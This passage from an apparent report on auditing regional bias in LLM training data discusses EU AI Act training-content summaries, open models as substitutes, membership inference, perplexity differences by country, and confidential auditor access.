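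So far the field has been of little use. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl but didn't identify the snapshots. An outsider who knew the snapshots could at least examine the raw pages, though not the developer's filtered selection.

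### Who has complied

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

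By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using up to 242 checks of how well the developer completed the template:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
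| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a detailed assessment, the AI Accountability Lab gave Anthropic's section on crawled data 65% for transparency but 24% for usefulness. Anthropic had described its crawler adequately but given too little detail about what the crawler collected.

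A good grade does not mean that an auditor could find a bias. Bria 3.2 scored well partly because its developer reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data. For regional audits, Blankvoort and colleagues give a better example in Bielik, a Polish model adapted from one of Mistral's. Its developers used an optional field to report that they had added Polish and EU legal text and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. An auditor needs this kind of regional detail, but here it covers only the data used to adapt the model.

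Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to the Dublin group, the office is also investigating compliance with the summary rule. Even full compliance would leave the mix of sources secret, because the template does not require providers to disclose it.

### Open models as substitutes

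Fully open projects let outsiders measure what these summaries leave out. The Olmo 3 team released its corpus, code and intermediate versions of its models, so a researcher can count the pages about a country, remove some of them and train again. The Swiss developers of Apertus released the scripts that prepared their data. They report training on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English.

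What outsiders can learn depends on which corpus they substitute for the secret one. Olmo 3's developers kept only English web pages, so outsiders cannot use its corpus to estimate how much French text comes from Senegal. Apertus is a better match for a multilingual chatbot, but it is a public project with 40% of its data in languages other than English, and a company may have made different choices.

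Findings about mechanisms carry over best from open models to closed ones. Closed models also learn by predicting tokens, so uneven proportions in their corpora should similarly affect the probabilities they assign. Many share a data source with open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl. If an imbalance arises because the crawler seldom reaches Malawian websites, it probably affects every corpus that relies heavily on that crawl.

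The size of a bias in a public corpus is much harder to extrapolate to a secret one. Companies add unknown amounts of text from their own crawlers, licensed archives, users' conversations and generated text. Anthropic also used text from physical documents. These additions could narrow or widen a regional gap, and post-training can change which regions a model favours.

A result from Olmo is only a prediction about Claude or GPT-6 until someone tests those models. Waight and colleagues did this kind of follow-up, testing commercial chatbots after their experiment on an open-weight model.

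### Completing phrases and recognizing documents

A model's output can reveal some of its training data. The simplest method is the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state media. An auditor could run the same test on a Kenyan newspaper, using passages that are hard to guess and comparing the results with those for similar passages published after the model's training cutoff. Web search has to be off, or the model could look up the endings.

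If a model correctly completes a phrase from a text, this suggests that the text, or a copy of it, was in the corpus. A failure shows very little, because models do not memorize most of their training text and developers may train them not to reproduce it. Models are also more likely to memorize text that appears many times, so the test is more likely to detect widely copied material. The number of phrases a model completes therefore doesn't show how much of a newspaper's output is in the corpus, since ten completed phrases could come from a thousand different articles or from one article copied on a thousand websites.

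Membership inference tries to detect documents that a model cannot recite. It uses the model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training data, usually on the assumption that a model finds text it has seen slightly easier to predict. Because a weather report is easy to predict even when new, some versions subtract the score of a second model:

score = log p(text | tested model) − log p(text | reference model)

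A high score means the tested model predicts the text unusually well. The auditor has to choose a threshold above which to call the text a training document.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a document was in a model's training data, performs poorly on models trained on large corpora. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested it in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using open models trained on the Pile, a known corpus. In most settings, it barely beat guessing. A document that a model sees once among billions leaves little trace, and a new article may share many phrases with old ones. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older training texts with newer texts, so the tests had partly detected when the texts were written.

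Later work improved the results but needed far more computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many reference models on samples of C4. In practical settings, the method still ranked a training document above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Combining scores from many documents can help an auditor detect training data. Suppose training documents score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than other documents. Given one of each, an auditor who guessed that the higher-scoring document was the training document would be right only about 53% of the time. With 2,000 of each, the difference between the averages would be about three times its standard error, which is large enough to detect.

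But the two groups must be alike in every other way, which is hard to achieve with regional text. A model may predict one newspaper better because it trained on that newspaper, or because it trained on others like it. This distinction may not matter much for an audit of regional bias. The auditor needs to know whether the model learned enough from text like the region's own, and can test that more directly.

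### How well a model predicts text from different places

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, compared how well models predicted English tweets from around the world. They collected tweets posted within 25 kilometres of 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep the subjects similar, they built collections containing one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "school", "money" and "food". This produced 86,186 collections averaging about 3,910 words each.

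They measured each model's perplexity on every sub-corpus. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, which pretraining reduces, so lower is better. An average penalty of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The researchers tested three sizes each of OPT, an English model family from Facebook, and BLOOM, which trained on 46 languages. They expressed the results in standard deviations from each model's average, so a negative number means that the model predicted a country's tweets better than usual:

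| Country | Largest OPT model tested | Largest BLOOM model tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| Pakistan | +0.11 | +0.90 |
| India | +1.06 | +1.13 |
| Philippines | +1.01 | +1.52 |
| Malaysia | +1.38 | +1.16 |

The pattern was stable. Apart from the smallest BLOOM model, the two families' scores correlated in the upper 0.80s, although the models were trained on different corpora. Larger models had much the same skew as smaller ones. When the researchers split the tweets from 153 well-covered places by date, the two halves differed significantly in only a handful of places.

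Differences within countries were sometimes large too. The averages for places in the United Kingdom had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. A single score for India therefore hides places whose English the models predicted fairly well.

Dunn and colleagues argue that these scores indicate where the training text came from. That is plausible, but the scores could also reflect the tweets themselves. For example, Indian and Philippine tweets may contain more words from other languages, which would make them harder for any mainly English model. The researchers used two language classifiers to select English tweets, but those can let mixed text through. If the tweets themselves were harder, that would also explain why two models with different corpora gave such similar results.

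A simple count of web pages does not explain some other results. The BLOOM model predicted English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia better than those from Australia. The researchers knew where people had posted but not where they were from, so some of those tweets may have come from tourists or foreign residents. A country's population, income per person and air traffic did not explain the scores either.

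These models are now old and small, with no more than 3 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues later applied the same idea to dates, using versions of Wikipedia articles. A search of RedPajama's corpus confirmed what the model's predictions had suggested. This supports using predictions to infer a corpus's contents, although versions of one article are much easier to compare than tweets from different countries.

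Comparison with an open model whose corpus is known could make the regional test more informative. Suppose the open model's average penalty is 3.4 on Indian tweets and 3.0 on American ones, while a closed model's is 3.1 and 2.9. The gap is 0.4 for the open model and 0.2 for the closed one. Any extra difficulty in the Indian tweets affects both models, so the smaller gap suggests that the closed model learned more from similar text. But the closed model may also be more capable and cope better with unfamiliar text. Testing several open models of different sizes would help separate these explanations. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the penalties would also need to be measured per character.

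These methods all require token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Mansour and Heckel estimate the training mixture from generated text alone, but they used base models, and companies usually offer only chat models.

### Reasons for secrecy, and access for vetted auditors

Developers keep their corpora secret partly because choosing and filtering text is expensive and a rival could copy a successful method. When xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, it argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The EU template partly accommodates this concern by leaving out the exact mix of sources. But an auditor of regional bias could learn a lot from a table of token counts by country and year, which would reveal much less than the corpus and its filtering code.

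Developers also have a legal reason to keep their sources secret, because a list could be used against them in copyright lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of users' comments, and that none of the summaries it examined mentioned the data sources involved in current lawsuits. One purpose of the EU rule is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so the risk of a lawsuit is a weak argument against disclosure in the EU.

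Privacy is a better reason to withhold the text itself. A web corpus contains names, addresses and personal stories, and releasing it could spread material that people have since deleted. Companies may also have promised to keep licensed archives and users' conversations private. These concerns apply much less to totals by country, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person.

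Security is a reason to keep some details private. Someone who knew which websites a developer favoured and exactly how its filters worked could write pages designed to pass them. But secrecy offers only limited protection, because anyone can guess that a corpus includes Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a government or company has planted text in the corpus.

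Giving vetted auditors confidential access would answer many of these objections. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can already request data from large online platforms. For AI models, the AI Act gives access mainly to the regulator. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office that is much more detailed than the public template requires, covering the origin of their data, how they cleaned and filtered it, and, where applicable, their methods for detecting bias.

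The Commission can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict its access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people and has to deal with risks such as cyberattacks as well as bias (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has also said that it will not check whether particular works were in a developer's training data.

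A regional audit would not require copying the corpus. The auditor could send the developer a program that counts documents by country, language and year, before and after each filter, and receive only the totals. To check that the developer had run it on the real corpus, the auditor could inspect random documents on the company's premises and test whether the model completes distinctive phrases from them.

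The auditor would still face the usual problems of a data audit, including the many documents with no identifiable region. But by comparing each region's totals before and after a filter, the auditor could see whether the filter removed a much larger share of the pages labelled Indian than of those labelled American. The developer could then retrain a small model without that filter to see whether the model's answers changed.
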